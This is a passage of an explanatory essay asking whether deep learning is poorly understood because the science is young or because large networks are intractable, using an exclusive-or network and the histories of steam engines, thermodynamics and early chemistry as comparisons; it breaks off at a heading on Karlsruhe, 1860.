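# Why deep learning is poorly understood: a young science or an intractable object

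## What there is to understand in a neural network, and two explanations of why so little is understood

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called weights. Programmers don't write the weights by hand; an automatic procedure called training adjusts them repeatedly until the program's outputs fit a large collection of examples. Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses networks with many layers, and it is used in today's chatbots, image generators and coding assistants. These systems work well, but nobody can say in detail why training succeeds as often as it does, or how a large trained network arrives at a given answer.

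People explain this ignorance in two ways. Some hold that the science is young and that theory will catch up with the machines, as it has before. Others hold that large trained networks are inherently too hard to understand in the way people hope, so more time won't help. Which explanation is right depends a good deal on what one wants to understand, and this is easiest to see in a network with only nine weights.

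### A network to check by hand

Networks consist of units. A unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and one more number called the bias, and passes the total through a simple fixed function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive total alone and turns a negative one into zero. Training adjusts the biases as well as the weights, so people usually count both as weights, or parameters.

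Exclusive-or is a function of two inputs, each 0 or 1, that outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that it cannot be computed by a single unit that answers yes or no according to whether the weighted total of its inputs passes a threshold. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, explain why geometrically. If the four possible inputs are the corners of a square, the unit draws one straight line across it, with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. The two corners that need a "yes" are diagonally opposite, so no straight line can separate them from the other two.

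Adding two units between the inputs and the output, known as hidden units, solves the problem. Jurafsky and Martin give a set of weights that works. All three units are ReLUs. Each hidden unit has a weight of 1 on each input, with a bias of 0 for hidden unit A and −1 for hidden unit B. The output unit has a weight of 1 on A, a weight of −2 on B, and a bias of 0.

| Inputs | Hidden unit A | Hidden unit B | Output |
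|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | −1, so 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

This network is easy to explain. Unit A counts the inputs that are on. Unit B stays at zero unless both inputs are on, in which case the output unit uses it to cancel the count. Anyone who understands this can also predict the effect of damage. If unit B is removed, the network simply adds its inputs, giving outputs of 0, 1, 1 and 2.

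### What training does

Jurafsky and Martin copied those nine numbers from a 2016 work by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues instead of training a network to find them. Training normally finds the weights. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, set out the procedure in 1986, and its descendants train networks today. It starts from small random weights. If all the weights started equal, the hidden units would always receive identical corrections, so the network could never reach a solution that needed unequal weights. The computer feeds in an example, runs the network forward and compares the output with the right answer. Then it works backwards from the output, layer by layer, to find how the error would change if each weight rose a little, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In symbols, a weight w becomes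 w − η·∂E/∂w, where E is the error and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on exclusive-or hundreds of times. In one run, a network with a single hidden unit and direct links from inputs to output reached a solution after 558 passes through the four examples. Its weights were untidy numbers such as −4.2 and −6.4. In the solution the researchers had drawn by hand, the hidden unit came on when both inputs were on, but in the trained network it came on when both were off. They had to look inside the network to find this out, and they wrote that they had no definitive answers yet about what hidden units training produces.

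The results sometimes surprised the researchers. They trained a network to recognise whether a string of six zeros and ones reads the same in both directions, and found that two hidden units were enough. Mirrored positions had weights of equal size and opposite sign, so any symmetric string cancelled to zero. The weights on each side of the middle were in the ratio 1:2:4, which gave every possible half-string its own total, so no asymmetric string could cancel. Nobody had designed this solution, but the network had so few weights that the researchers could work it out afterwards.

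### From nine weights to a trillion

Mistral (2026), a company in Paris, lists 1.05 trillion parameters for its model Mistral Large 4. Anyone can download them, as Stanciuc reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). The Chinese company Moonshot AI released a larger open-weight model, Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

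Reading Mistral's weights at one per second, day and night, would take a person about 33,000 years. The model uses only 52 billion of them for any one task, but reading just those would take about 1,650 years. The weights are also harder to understand than to read, because a weight of −6.4 can't be interpreted without knowing what the units at either end of the connection are doing.

Anyone with a neural network's weights and the hardware to run them can look at any number, record what any unit computes on any input, change something and run the model again. Some companies keep their weights private, but their own researchers can read them and don't understand the networks any better. The difficulty is complexity rather than opacity, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues put it in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026).

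### Three things one may want

One thing people want is a theory of training that predicts how networks change and perform during training, usually through averages and other summary quantities. The exclusive-or experiments offer a very small example. Yves Chauvin, a student in the 1986 group, varied the number of hidden units, H, and counted how often he had to present the examples before the network learned the task. He found an average of about 245 presentations with two hidden units and about 120 with 32. Rumelhart and colleagues summarise his results with the formula 280 − 33 log₂ H, which includes no individual weights. It comes close to both figures and held up to roughly 40 hidden units.

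Chauvin's formula only summarises measurements. A theory would derive it from the training rule and show where it stops holding. Simon and colleagues want a mathematical theory that starts from first principles, makes numerical predictions that experiments confirm, and spares engineers much of their tuning. Engineers would then know before an expensive training run how well a design will do and which settings suit it. They have long worked by trial and error instead. *Foundations Built for a General Theory of Neural Networks*, published in Quanta Magazine in 2019, describes engineers running a thousand networks to see which one does the job.

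An excellent theory of this sort could still fail to explain how a particular model behaves. It might correctly predict that a network will get 2 per cent of cases wrong without showing which cases, or why those. That requires an account of how this particular trained network produces its outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to supply one by working out which internal features and steps produce the behaviour. They use the word "circuit" for a part of a network that carries out an identifiable piece of its computation. Unit B and its connections are close to the smallest possible circuit.

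A successful account of a network has to be short enough for a person to follow, and it has to predict what the network does on new inputs and what happens when someone alters a part, as the account of unit B does. It also has to cover most of what the network does. Explaining a few well-chosen examples is a start, but it can leave most of the network unexplained. Simon and colleagues compare the theory of training to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and point out that interpretability deals largely with meanings, which are hard to put into equations.

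Another kind of understanding is a guarantee, a proof that a network will always or never do a certain thing, whatever the input. We can prove one for the exclusive-or network. Suppose its inputs can be any two numbers, not just zeros and ones, and call their sum s. The output is 0 while s is below 0, rises to 1 as s goes from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 as s goes from 1 to 2, and stays at 0 after that. The output is therefore always between 0 and 1. This two-line proof covers infinitely many inputs, which a million successful tests could not do.

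A proof that a network works need not explain how it works. The four rows of the table prove that the network computes exclusive-or correctly, even to a reader who has no idea what the hidden units are for. But checking every row is practical only when there are few rows, and a network with 100 on-off inputs has more than 10³⁰ rows. A guarantee for a large network therefore needs a cleverer method, and whether a fast one can exist is a question for the theory of computation.

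### Worst case, average case and NP-hard

Suppose someone has to seat 60 wedding guests at three large tables and has a list of pairs who must not share a table. Checking a finished plan is quick, since it only takes going down the list to see whether any of those pairs sit together. Finding a plan may be much harder. There are about 4 × 10²⁸ ways to seat the guests, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need more than a trillion years to try them all. There are better methods than trying every plan, and almost any sensible one works when the list has only a few pairs. If the list includes nearly every pair, one soon finds four guests who must all be kept apart, which is impossible with three tables, so the search can stop. The hard cases are certain lists between these extremes.

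The worst case is how hard the problem is on the hardest possible list of feuds. The average case is how hard it is on typical lists, which depends on how "typical" is defined. The worst case can be much harder than the average case.

The seating problem is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in a large class, roughly the search problems in which a proposed answer is quick to check. Nobody knows a method that solves an NP-hard problem quickly in every case, and finding one would give fast methods for the entire class. Most computer scientists think no such method exists, though no one has proved it. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so the seating for a particular wedding may still be easy to arrange.

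The worst case and the usual case also differ in training. Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on exclusive-or hundreds of times and saw two runs get stuck, both in networks with two hidden units. The network they show stayed at an output of 0.5 for two of the four inputs, and further training did not help. Training is therefore not guaranteed to succeed, though in these runs it usually did. Simon and colleagues say the theory they see coming favours accurate predictions of average behaviour over strict bounds on the worst case.

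### The youth explanation and the intractability explanation

The youth explanation says that deep learning is poorly understood because the science is young, and that theory will follow the working systems. Simon and colleagues argue this for the theory of training. Deep learning's practical success is recent, they write, and some of the regularities that most need explaining were discovered only with the large models of the last few years. Major sciences have usually taken at least several decades to develop. They list ten open problems and expect a theory to solve them within the next decade. That forecast is useful because, without a date, the youth explanation is hard to refute, since any failure so far can be attributed to the field's youth.

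If the youth of the science fully explains why so little is understood, the theory of training should produce laws that also hold for networks larger than the ones researchers found them in. Accounts of particular networks should take less work to produce, become more complete, and improve faster than the models grow. Researchers should also become able to give guarantees, perhaps like those engineers give for a bridge, with stated loads and conditions. Decades of well-funded work that never got past toy networks would be evidence against this explanation.

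The intractability explanation is that understanding is poor because of the nature of large trained networks. Training rewards a network for fitting its data, and ordinarily does not reward it for being easy to understand. If a network's behaviour depends on an enormous number of small interacting details, a true account of it will also be enormous, and a short one will leave things out. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) leans towards this explanation. It grants that deep learning has partial theories, but holds that the field is peculiar in the kind of limits it has, because often no one can tell whether a behaviour comes from single units, the interplay of layers, the course of training, the data or a mixture of these.

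Theorems also support the intractability explanation. *On the Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (2017), for example, proves that a broad class of algorithms cannot efficiently learn certain functions computed by networks with one hidden layer, even on well-behaved inputs. A theory of why training succeeds therefore has to draw on something special about the tasks and data that people actually use.

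If the intractability explanation is right, the theory of training may still succeed, because averages may be simple even where details are not. But progress in explaining particular networks should stall, with an unexplained remainder that does not shrink or that grows with the model. Guarantees that hold for every input should remain limited to small networks, narrow properties, or networks designed to make proofs easier. A short account of a large model that covered nearly all its behaviour and survived testing would be strong evidence against this view.

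Both explanations can be true, but of different questions. The science of training averages may simply be young, while a guarantee for every input to a trillion-weight model may be permanently out of reach. A result on one question is therefore weak evidence about another. Chauvin's formula held without anyone examining individual weights, and a proof that some question about networks is NP-hard doesn't settle how typical networks behave or what a patient researcher could learn about a single one. The explanations conflict most directly over accounts of particular networks. If the youth explanation is right, these accounts should steadily improve, whereas the intractability explanation implies that some part of a network will stay unexplained however much work is done.

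## Steam engines before thermodynamics, 1712 to 1865

People who favour the youth explanation often point to the steam engine. Thomas Newcomen, an English ironmonger, built the first practical one in 1712. Engineers kept improving it for more than a century before anyone could say how much work an engine can get from its fuel. The answer came from thermodynamics, which took shape around 1850. Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* describes thermodynamics as perhaps the best example of theory growing out of tinkering, and reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks AI research is going through a similar phase.

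### From Newcomen to Watt

Newcomen's engine used steam mainly to make a vacuum. Steam filled a cylinder under a piston, a jet of cold water condensed it, and the pressure of the outside air pushed the piston down. A beam connected the piston to a pump in the mine.

The principle behind Newcomen's engine came from seventeenth-century science. Evangelista Torricelli had shown that the air exerts pressure, Otto von Guericke had shown how hard it presses on an empty vessel, and around 1690 Denis Papin had moved a piston by condensing steam beneath it. Nobody knows how much of this Newcomen had read.

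But engineers had no theory of heat to help them burn less coal, so they tried different designs. William Pole's *A treatise on the Cornish pumping engine* (1844) describes them making the fireplace smaller and then larger again, leading the flame around the boiler in a spiral, and building boilers out of granite with metal tubes running through them.

In 1769 the civil engineer John Smeaton measured and compared the performance of fifteen engines around Newcastle. Engineers later expressed such results as "duty", the number of pounds of water an engine raises by one foot for each bushel of coal it burns. The average duty of the fifteen engines was 5.59 million. The range was from 3.22 million to 7.44 million, so two engines of the same general design could differ by a factor of more than two.

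According to Pole, Smeaton's own improvements raised the duty by 40 or 50 per cent. *James Watt, Instrument Maker* (2021) reports that one engine, built in 1775, delivered 72 horsepower, compared with 60 from its predecessors combined, and used roughly 60 per cent as much coal. Smeaton could tell from his measurements which changes helped, but not how much more improvement was possible.

James Watt, who made instruments at the University of Glasgow, found the Newcomen engine's largest source of waste. A jet of cold water cooled the whole cylinder on every stroke, and the next charge of steam had to heat it again. Watt's engine condensed the steam in a separate vessel, so the cylinder could stay hot and the condenser cold. He patented the idea in 1769.

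Pole reports that seventeen of Watt's engines in Cornwall had an average duty of about 19.6 million in 1793. The best engine of that period, at the Herland mine, reached 27 million. Watt went to see it, called it perfect, and reportedly said that no further improvement could be expected. Pole adds that engineers had raised the figure four- or fivefold within half a century.

### The Cornish engines

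Cornish mines produced metal but no coal, so fuel was expensive and owners cared about duty. From 1811 a mine captain, Joel Lean, published monthly reports that let everyone compare engines. The average duty in these reports rose from 19.3 million in 1812 to 48.7 million in 1838. An existing Watt engine at Stray Park doubled its duty in less than three years through better management and small alterations.

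Much of the later gain came from using steam at high pressure and letting it expand. A valve admitted steam for only the first part of the stroke, then closed, and the trapped steam pushed the piston the rest of the way. According to Grace's Guide, a reference work on British industry, Richard Trevithick converted one of Watt's engines to work this way, using his own high-pressure boiler. Insulation helped too. Captain Samuel Grose began wrapping hot parts of his engines in the 1820s, and Pole credits him with a general improvement across the county.

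Watt wrote in 1769 that the cylinder should stay as hot as the steam entering it. But *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023), a history of engine design, finds that builders insulated cylinders only sporadically for decades afterwards. Most of them thought steam pushed a piston the way water pushes a wheel. On this view, the cylinder had to be warm enough to prevent condensation, but there was no obvious reason to keep it as hot as possible.

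A wrong theory could do more harm than none. Arthur Woolf, who built engines that passed steam through two cylinders in turn, believed that steam at 20 pounds per square inch would expand to twenty times its volume before its pressure fell to that of the air, steam at 30 pounds to thirty times, and so on. This greatly overstated the expansion and led him to make the first cylinder far too small. When the engine failed, he spent his time looking for a nonexistent leak in the pistons. He built a better engine after years of trial and error.

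### Carnot's argument

In *Reflections on the motive power of heat* (1824), the French engineer Sadi Carnot wrote that people improved steam engines "almost by chance". He asked whether improvement had a limit, and whether another substance, such as air or alcohol vapour, would work better than steam.

He answered with an imaginary engine, a cylinder of air with a piston, that works between a hot body and a cold one in four steps:

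1. The air touches the hot body and expands, taking in heat but staying at the same temperature.
2. The air, now isolated, goes on expanding and cools to the temperature of the cold body.
3. The air touches the cold body while the piston compresses it, and it gives up heat.
4. The air, isolated again, undergoes further compression until it is as hot as at the start.

Hot air pushes harder than cold air, so the expansion yields more work than the compression requires. Heat never passes directly between bodies at noticeably different temperatures, because the air's temperature changes only through changes in its volume. The engine can therefore run backwards, consuming work and carrying heat from the cold body to the hot one.

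Suppose such an engine gets 20 units of work by letting some heat pass from the hot body to the cold one. Running backwards, it needs 20 units to return that heat. If another engine could get 25 units from the same heat, it could drive the first engine backwards, restore everything to its starting point and have 5 units left over. The pair could repeat this forever without fuel. Carnot took such perpetual motion to be impossible. Therefore, no engine working between the same two temperatures can get more work from the same heat than a reversible one, and all reversible engines must get the same amount, whatever substance is inside them.

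He tested this on published scientific data. For 1,000 units of heat passing through a one-degree drop in temperature at around 78 °C, he calculated 1.212 units of work with steam and 1.230 with alcohol vapour, where one unit of work lifts a cubic metre of water by a metre. The modern formula gives about 1.22.

This result is remarkable because Carnot's argument used a mistaken theory of heat. Most physicists of his day thought heat was an indestructible fluid called caloric. On this theory, heat produces work only by falling from a higher temperature to a lower one, as water turns a wheel by falling, and none of the heat is used up. In reality, an engine converts some of the heat into work.

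Over a fall of one degree near 78 °C, less than 0.3 per cent of the heat is converted to work, so the mistake hardly affects the answer, but it does over larger falls. Carnot estimated that 1,000 units of heat falling through 1,000 degrees could yield about 560 units of work, though he warned that the figure was very rough. The entire energy of that heat is only about 427 units, so his maximum exceeded the energy available.

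Carnot also doubted the theory of heat he had built on. He wrote in the book that it did not seem unquestionably solid and that it left many experiments almost inexplicable. In private notes, he treated heat as a form of motion and estimated how much work was equivalent to a given quantity of heat. He died of cholera in 1832, aged 36, and his brother published the notes decades later.

### Energy and entropy

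Few people noticed the book. Émile Clapeyron, a locomotive engineer, put its argument into calculus in 1834 and drew it on the indicator diagram, which plots the pressure in a cylinder as the piston moves. The area inside the curve measures the work done. John Southern, who worked for Watt's firm, had devised the diagram in 1796 by fixing a pencil to a pressure gauge. Even Clapeyron seems to have seen no practical use for the theory, according to *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam*.

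In the 1840s James Joule, a Manchester brewer and physicist, showed that stirring a liquid produces heat and measured how much work it takes to produce a given amount of heat. If work could create heat, heat was not the indestructible fluid that caloric theory assumed. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, recognized this difficulty in his 1849 account of Carnot's theory. He kept the caloric assumption as the most probable basis then available, but said that the whole theory of heat might need rebuilding.

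Rudolf Clausius in 1850, and Thomson shortly afterwards, found a way to keep Carnot's limit and give up caloric. In the same two-engine comparison, heat now turns into work. Both engines take in 100 units of heat. The reversible engine converts 20 to work and discards 80, while the rival converts 25 and discards 75. If the rival drives the reversible engine backwards, the hot body ends up as it began, 5 units of work are left over, and the cold body has lost 5 units of heat.

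The pair would get work just by cooling its surroundings, so a ship with such an engine could cross an ocean on the warmth of the sea. This would not create energy from nothing, so the old objection to perpetual motion does not rule it out, but nobody has ever seen it happen. Clausius and Thomson each stated an impossibility of this kind as a separate principle, the second law of thermodynamics.

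In 1865 Clausius gave the name entropy to the quantity behind the law. When a body receives heat Q reversibly at absolute temperature T (degrees Celsius plus 273), its entropy rises by Q/T. When it gives heat up, its entropy falls by the same rule. A reversible engine leaves total entropy unchanged, so the amount the hot body loses must equal the amount the cold body gains:

Q_hot / T_hot = Q_cold / T_cold

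The work an engine does is the difference between the heat it takes in and the heat it discards. In an ideal engine, the work is a fraction 1 − T_cold/T_hot of the heat taken in. Real engines increase total entropy, so they convert a smaller fraction into work.

### How close the engines came

This formula lets us reexamine the old duty figures. Carnot put the heat from burning carbon at 7,000 units per kilogram, which means that a pound of it can warm 7,000 pounds of water by one degree Celsius. Warming one pound of water by one degree takes as much energy as lifting 1,400 pounds by one foot. A bushel of coal weighed about 94 pounds, so by Carnot's figure burning it released 94 × 7,000 × 1,400, or about 920 million, foot-pounds.

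| Engine | Duty (millions) | Share of the coal's heat turned into work |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomen type, Newcastle average, 1769 | 5.59 | 0.6% |
| Newcomen type, Poldice in Cornwall, 1778 | 7.04 | 0.8% |
| Watt, Cornish average, 1793 | 19.6 | 2.1% |
| Watt, Herland, 1798 | 27 | 2.9% |
| Good Cornish engines, average in the 1840s | 55 | 6% |
| Best Cornish engine in regular work, 1840 | 98 | 10.6% |

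The first four duties come from Pole and the last two from Thomson. The percentages are approximate because both coal and bushels varied from place to place.

Newcomen and Watt used steam at little more than atmospheric pressure, so its temperature was around 100 °C. With a condenser at 20 °C, Carnot's limit on efficiency is 1 − 293/373, or about 21 per cent. The Newcomen engines reached roughly a thirtieth of this limit, the average Watt engine a tenth, and the engine that Watt called perfect about a seventh.

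Higher pressure makes steam hotter, which raises the limit on efficiency. Thomson assumed 140 °C in a Cornish boiler and 30 °C in the condenser, for which the modern formula gives a limit of 27 per cent. The best engine in regular work reached two-fifths of this limit, even with the heat that escaped up the chimney counted as a loss. Its builders had achieved fourteen times the duty of the Poldice engines without thermodynamics.

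### What engineers did with the theory

Engineers could never have found an upper bound on efficiency by trial and error. A thousand tests can show that no engine so far has exceeded 10 per cent, but not whether 11 is possible. Carnot's limit also showed engineers which variables mattered. Hotter steam or a colder condenser raises the limit, while replacing the water with alcohol has no effect on it.

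This explained why high pressure worked in some engines but not in others. Jacob Perkins had built an engine that used steam at 35 atmospheres, far above normal practice, and people claimed that it saved nine-tenths of the coal. Carnot noted that these claims had not been confirmed. He also noted that the engine's small cylinder gave the steam no room to expand, so it went to the condenser still hot and most of the possible work was lost.

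Engineers first put the theory to practical use in Glasgow in the 1850s. William Rankine, a professor of engineering there, taught thermodynamics to shipbuilders and expressed Carnot's limit as simple arithmetic. John Elder, who built marine engines, revived the two-cylinder design and probably took Rankine's advice to surround the cylinders with hot steam. According to *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam*, his ship *Valparaiso* burned 25 per cent less coal than an equivalent ship with single cylinders. A typical ocean steamer of the 1860s needed five pounds of coal per horsepower per hour, and by about 1890 the best needed one and a half. By the same conversion as before, that is a rise in efficiency from about 4 per cent to over 13 per cent.

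This is good evidence that the theory was useful, but not that it transformed what engines could do. The best Cornish engine had reached an efficiency of more than 10 per cent by 1840, and Thomson cites a trial of another, at the Fowey Consols mine, that works out at over 13 per cent. Those engines were huge, slow machines standing over mine shafts. Marine engineers had to get similar fuel economy from engines that fitted in a ship's hull, and they learned from the theory which features of the Cornish engines were worth copying.

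Rudolf Diesel used it more directly when he set out in the 1890s to build an engine that followed Carnot's cycle, compressing air until it became hot enough to ignite the fuel. He had to abandon part of the cycle because the pressures were impractical, but his engine of 1897 turned about a quarter of its fuel's heat into work. Carnot had suggested compressing air before heating it, and using the hot exhaust to boil water for a steam engine, as many power stations do now.

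Engineers could tell from Carnot's limit that an engine was wasting heat, but they had to discover for themselves where the heat was going. Carnot thought that two cylinders were better than one mainly because they spread the force more evenly. Robert Thurston, who edited the English translation of Carnot's book, wrote in 1890 that this was only a small part of the reason. Steam was condensing on the cylinder walls, which wasted between a quarter and half of the heat, or more, in simple engines. Dividing the expansion among several cylinders reduced this loss.

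Thermodynamics takes no account of individual particles. A litre of steam at 100 °C contains about 2 × 10²² molecules, but its pressure, volume and temperature are enough to describe its state. Researchers who want a theory of training hope to find summary quantities that work as well for neural networks.

### How good a precedent it is

Newcomen's engine depended on the earlier discovery of air pressure. The popular story that practical men built the engine and scientists explained it afterwards omits this earlier science. How much Watt's engine depended on the science of heat is disputed.

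Joseph Black, a chemist at Glasgow, had discovered latent heat, the large amount of heat that water absorbs as it boils without getting hotter and releases when the steam condenses. John Robison, who edited Black's lectures, wrote that Watt owed his improvements to Black's teaching, and Black believed that his discovery had suggested the new engine. Watt denied this in *History of the origin of Mr Watt's improvements on the steam-engine*, a letter of 1814.

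By his own account, Watt measured how much steam a small Newcomen engine used on each stroke and how much cold water it took to condense that steam. It puzzled him that so little steam could heat so much water, so he asked Black, who explained latent heat. But Watt wrote that this explanation "did not lead to the improvements I afterwards made". He credited two simpler facts, that cold bodies condense steam and that water in a vacuum boils at a much lower temperature than usual. From the second he concluded that a cylinder could hold a good vacuum only if it cooled down on every stroke, which was the waste he wanted to avoid.

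He was defending his own reputation half a century after the event, so his word doesn't settle the question, and historians still disagree. Some say that science gained more from the steam engine than it contributed to it. *James Watt, Instrument Maker* reports this view but gives the physics of heat some credit for Watt's success. Donald Cardwell's *From Watt to Clausius* (1971) placed Black and Watt at the start of a line that leads to thermodynamics. Others object that this reads a later science back into their work. Even on Watt's own telling, though, he relied on laboratory facts and careful measurement, but he had no general theory of engines.

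Carnot's book came 112 years after Newcomen's engine, Clausius's paper 138 years after it, and the word "entropy" 153 years after it. The ten-year forecast of Simon and colleagues is far shorter, though far more people work on neural networks than ever worked on heat. Thermodynamics also depended on more than time. Carnot published a sound argument for the limit in 1824, but it had little effect for a quarter of a century, until Joule's experiments forced physicists to reconsider what heat was.

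The comparison with a trained network is also limited because Newcomen knew what every valve and rod in his engine was for, having put them there. He could have explained why a particular engine had stopped and predicted what would happen if someone removed a part, even though he had no general law. The builders of a large neural network have no such account of its parts, and thermodynamics did not have to supply one for steam engines. The precedent therefore supports the youth explanation for the theory of training, but it provides very little evidence about whether anyone will be able to explain a particular trained network.

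## Chemistry before atomic theory, 1661 to 1929

In one respect, chemistry is a closer precedent for deep learning than the steam engine is. Dyers, metalworkers and acid makers had recipes that worked but, unlike Newcomen, did not know what their products consisted of. John Dalton set out his atomic theory in a book in 1808, and chemists took another hundred years to agree that atoms exist.

### Recipes without atoms

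People smelted copper and iron in prehistoric times. By the seventeenth century, alchemists did much of the skilled work with metals, salts and medicines. William Newman, a historian at Indiana University, says in Inside Science that they tested the purity of metals, refined salts, and made dyes, glass, fertilisers and perfumes. Lawrence Principe, a chemist and historian of science, credits them with perfecting distillation, which separates the parts of a mixture by boiling it.

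Industry grew in the same way. In 1746 John Roebuck of Birmingham began making sulphuric acid in chambers lined with lead, which could be far larger than the glass vessels others used. In 1791 Nicolas Leblanc patented a way to make soda, which soap and glass makers needed in bulk. He treated common salt with sulphuric acid, heated the result with chalk and coal, and washed out the soda with water. He did not know that soda contains a metal, sodium, which Humphry Davy first isolated in 1807. Dalton's table of 1808 still listed soda as an element.

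In 1856 William Perkin, an eighteen-year-old student in London, tried to make the malaria drug quinine. He knew which elements quinine contained and in what proportions, so he looked for a cheaper compound that would give the right total. In modern symbols, his sum was:

2 C₁₀H₁₃N + 3 O → C₂₀H₂₄N₂O₂ + H₂O

The sum is correct, but it also matters which atoms connect to which, and nobody knew that for either substance. Perkin got a reddish-brown powder. He tried again with a simpler compound, aniline, and got a black sludge. Alcohol drew a purple dye, mauve, out of the sludge, and within two years he was making it in his own factory. Chemists later found that the dye had formed only because his aniline was impure. They did not correctly work out the structures of the dye's main components until 1994.

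### What the alchemists got right

Alchemy, to which the computer scientist Ali Rahimi compared machine learning in 2017, was more respectable than its present reputation suggests. Robert Boyle argued in *The Sceptical Chymist* (1661) that nobody had shown that all bodies consist of the same few elements, and popular histories often treat the book as the beginning of chemistry. But Boyle was also an alchemist. Discover's *Isaac Newton, World's Most Famous Alchemist* describes a recipe for the philosophers' stone that Newton got from him. According to the magazine Distillations, alchemy and chemistry became separate subjects only in the eighteenth century, which is why the historian Lawrence Principe prefers to call the earlier subject "chymistry".

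Alchemists who tried to make gold thought that metals were compounds of mercury and sulphur, and that gold would form if the two combined in the right way, as they supposed happened in nature. The philosophers' stone was meant to help them combine. Christianity Today's *Thinking Like an Alchemist* (2014), a review of a book by Principe, compares the stone to a catalyst. On this theory, turning lead into gold only meant changing how its mercury and sulphur were combined. Lead ores often contain a little silver, so a refiner could watch a precious metal appear where none had been visible.

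Principe has repeated some of their experiments. Smithsonian Magazine's *Alchemy May Not Have Been Pseudoscience We Thought It Was* describes how he mixed gold with specially prepared mercury, sealed the lump in a flask and buried the flask in hot sand. One morning he found that a golden tree, branched like coral, had filled the flask. According to Bookforum (2013), his work persuaded him that the obscure texts and emblems of Renaissance alchemy often describe real procedures in code.

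This is good evidence that alchemists worked carefully and reported what they saw. It doesn't support their theory of metals, because the tree contained only the gold that Principe had put in. Still, an alchemist who saw it branch had some reason to believe that metals grow.

### Lavoisier's scales and Proust's copper

Weighing let chemists test such appearances. Water boiled long enough in a glass vessel leaves an earthy powder, and many people took this as proof that water can turn into earth. Around 1769 the French chemist Antoine Lavoisier heated water in a sealed glass vessel for 101 days. The vessel lost roughly as much weight as the powder weighed, so most of the powder had come from the glass.

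Lavoisier did something similar with metals. Most chemists thought that a substance gave off a material called phlogiston when it burned or rusted, yet tin becomes heavier when strong heating turns it to powder. In 1774 he heated tin in a sealed flask and found that the total weight did not change. When he opened the flask, air rushed in, and this air weighed as much as the tin had gained. The tin had therefore taken something out of the air in the flask, and he later named it oxygen.

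Lavoisier called a substance an element if chemists had not yet managed to break it down. His 1789 list had 33 entries, including gold, lead, mercury and sulphur, but also caloric, the supposed heat fluid that misled Carnot. By this rule, gold was an element only because every attempt to break it down had failed, and a better method might succeed.

In 1799 Joseph-Louis Proust reported in *Researches on Copper* that 100 pounds of copper always gave 180 pounds of green copper carbonate. Heating the carbonate left 125 pounds of black oxide, which agrees with the modern figure. Claude Louis Berthollet, another leading French chemist, thought that proportions normally varied with the amounts of the ingredients. Many of his examples were solutions or alloys, which are mixtures. But chemists had no independent test to distinguish mixtures from compounds, so the dispute was partly about what should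 count as a compound.

### Dalton and the two oxides of carbon

Dalton proposed that every element consists of atoms, that all atoms of one element have the same weight, and that compounds form when small whole numbers of atoms join. This explains Proust's fixed proportions, since every particle of a compound has the same make-up. It also has a consequence that can be checked with the two gases carbon forms with oxygen.

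One gram of carbon combines with 1.33 grams of oxygen in carbon monoxide and 2.67 grams in carbon dioxide. If matter were continuous, there would be no obvious reason for the second figure to be exactly twice the first, rather than 1.9 or 2.3 times. Atoms explain the ratio because each carbon atom holds one oxygen atom in the first gas and two in the second, and it cannot hold one and a half. Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms*, an annotated collection of the original papers, notes that Dalton saw such whole-number ratios as a prediction from his theory, although later chemists came to treat them as a separate law.

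Dalton wanted to use such figures to find the relative weights of atoms. For this he needed to know how many atoms of each kind a compound contains. He had no way of finding out, so he adopted a rule of simplicity. If chemists knew only one compound of two elements, he assumed that it contained one atom of each. In 1808, water was the only known compound of hydrogen and oxygen, so he took it to be HO.

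### Why it matters whether water is HO

The atomic weight calculated from the masses of elements that combine depends on the formula assumed for the compound. Eight grams of oxygen combine with one gram of hydrogen to make nine grams of water. If water is HO, the oxygen contains as many atoms as the hydrogen, so an oxygen atom weighs 8 times as much as a hydrogen atom. If water is H₂O, the oxygen contains half as many atoms as the hydrogen, so an oxygen atom weighs 16 times as much as a hydrogen atom.

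The mistake leads to wrong atomic weights for other elements. Carbon dioxide contains 3 grams of carbon for every 8 grams of oxygen. If an oxygen atom weighs 8, the two in carbon dioxide weigh 16 and the carbon atom weighs 6. If oxygen weighs 16, carbon weighs 12. Methane has 3 grams of carbon for every gram of hydrogen, so a chemist who thinks carbon weighs 6 will write its formula as CH₂, and one who thinks carbon weighs 12 will write CH₄.

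Dalton could have caught the error by comparing compounds, but his data were too rough. He assumed one atom of each element in water, in ammonia and in the gas now called nitric oxide. His weights of 7 for oxygen and 5 for nitrogen, taken from water and ammonia, implied that nitric oxide contains 1.4 times as much oxygen as nitrogen by weight. The best analyses available to him gave ratios between 1.15 and 1.36, which looked close enough. According to Le Moyne College, accurate analyses of water and ammonia would have led him to predict a ratio of 1.71, whereas the true ratio is 1.14.

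Even with better balances, chemists remained uncertain of the formulas. They could establish that magnesium oxide is 60 per cent magnesium and 40 per cent oxygen by weight without learning how many atoms of each that meant. They needed another kind of evidence, which Amedeo Avogadro had suggested in 1811 when he proposed that equal volumes of any two gases, at the same temperature and pressure, contain the same number of molecules. Two litres of hydrogen and one of oxygen give two litres of steam. If Avogadro was right, the steam contains twice as many molecules as the oxygen did, so each oxygen molecule must have split in two.

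Dalton could not accept Avogadro's idea that two oxygen atoms could form a pair, because he thought that caloric surrounded every atom and made atoms of the same gas repel each other. This false theory of heat hindered chemistry too, and most chemists did not use Avogadro's idea for nearly half a century.

### Karlsruhe, 1860

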